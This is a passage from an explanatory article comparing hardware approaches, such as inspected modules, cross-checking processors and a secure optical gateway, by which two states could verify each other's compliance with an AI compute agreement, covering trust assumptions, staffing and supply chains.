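The states would also need a secure alarm for disagreements between their processors, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

### What each approach leaves to trust

| Approach | What both states have to trust | What each state can supply itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspected module | The design, production controls, sampling and enclosure | A laboratory and design reviewers | A change that no inspection can see could affect every module |
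| Two processors in one device | The comparator and enclosure | One processor | Either state can halt the reports |
| Chips that share a key | The setup and the rules for using the key | At least one chip in each group | One chip can halt its group |
| A slow chip that checks a fast one | The isolation of the fast chip | The slow chip and its prepared questions | It pays for few kinds of calculation |
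| The secure gateway | The optical parts and the guarding of the building | Processors and an evaluation cluster | It has not had a hardware test and sees only traffic at the boundary |

The gateway spares inspectors the hardest part of verifying a shared module, which is checking whether millions of tiny transistors match a design. They check glass, cables and doors instead, which is easier, but they have to keep checking for as long as the agreement lasts. If covering one post takes five people and each state keeps two posts at each of 50 data centres, the two states would need about 1,000 people in total. A module in a tamper-evident enclosure could require only periodic visits.

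Cross-checking also needs two trustworthy supply chains. The United States and China can both make simple processors at home, but many other countries cannot and would have to rely on the American or Chinese bloc. B's hash processor would also sit in A's data centre for years, so even if B made it at home, B would need seals, inspections and a way to confirm that nobody had replaced it.

A root of trust can provide that confirmation even if only B trusts it. B could manufacture OpenTitan in its own foundry and use it to protect the signing key in its hash processor. A would not have to trust the chip, because A checks everything it sends. Open designs would therefore be useful even if the two states never shared a module, as long as they did not build their devices from the same code.

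The two approaches can also work together. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add protection, although their gateway does not depend on them. A shared module could report on work inside a rack that the gateway cannot monitor. If the module gave false reports, they would still have to match the traffic the gateway had recorded to avoid detection.
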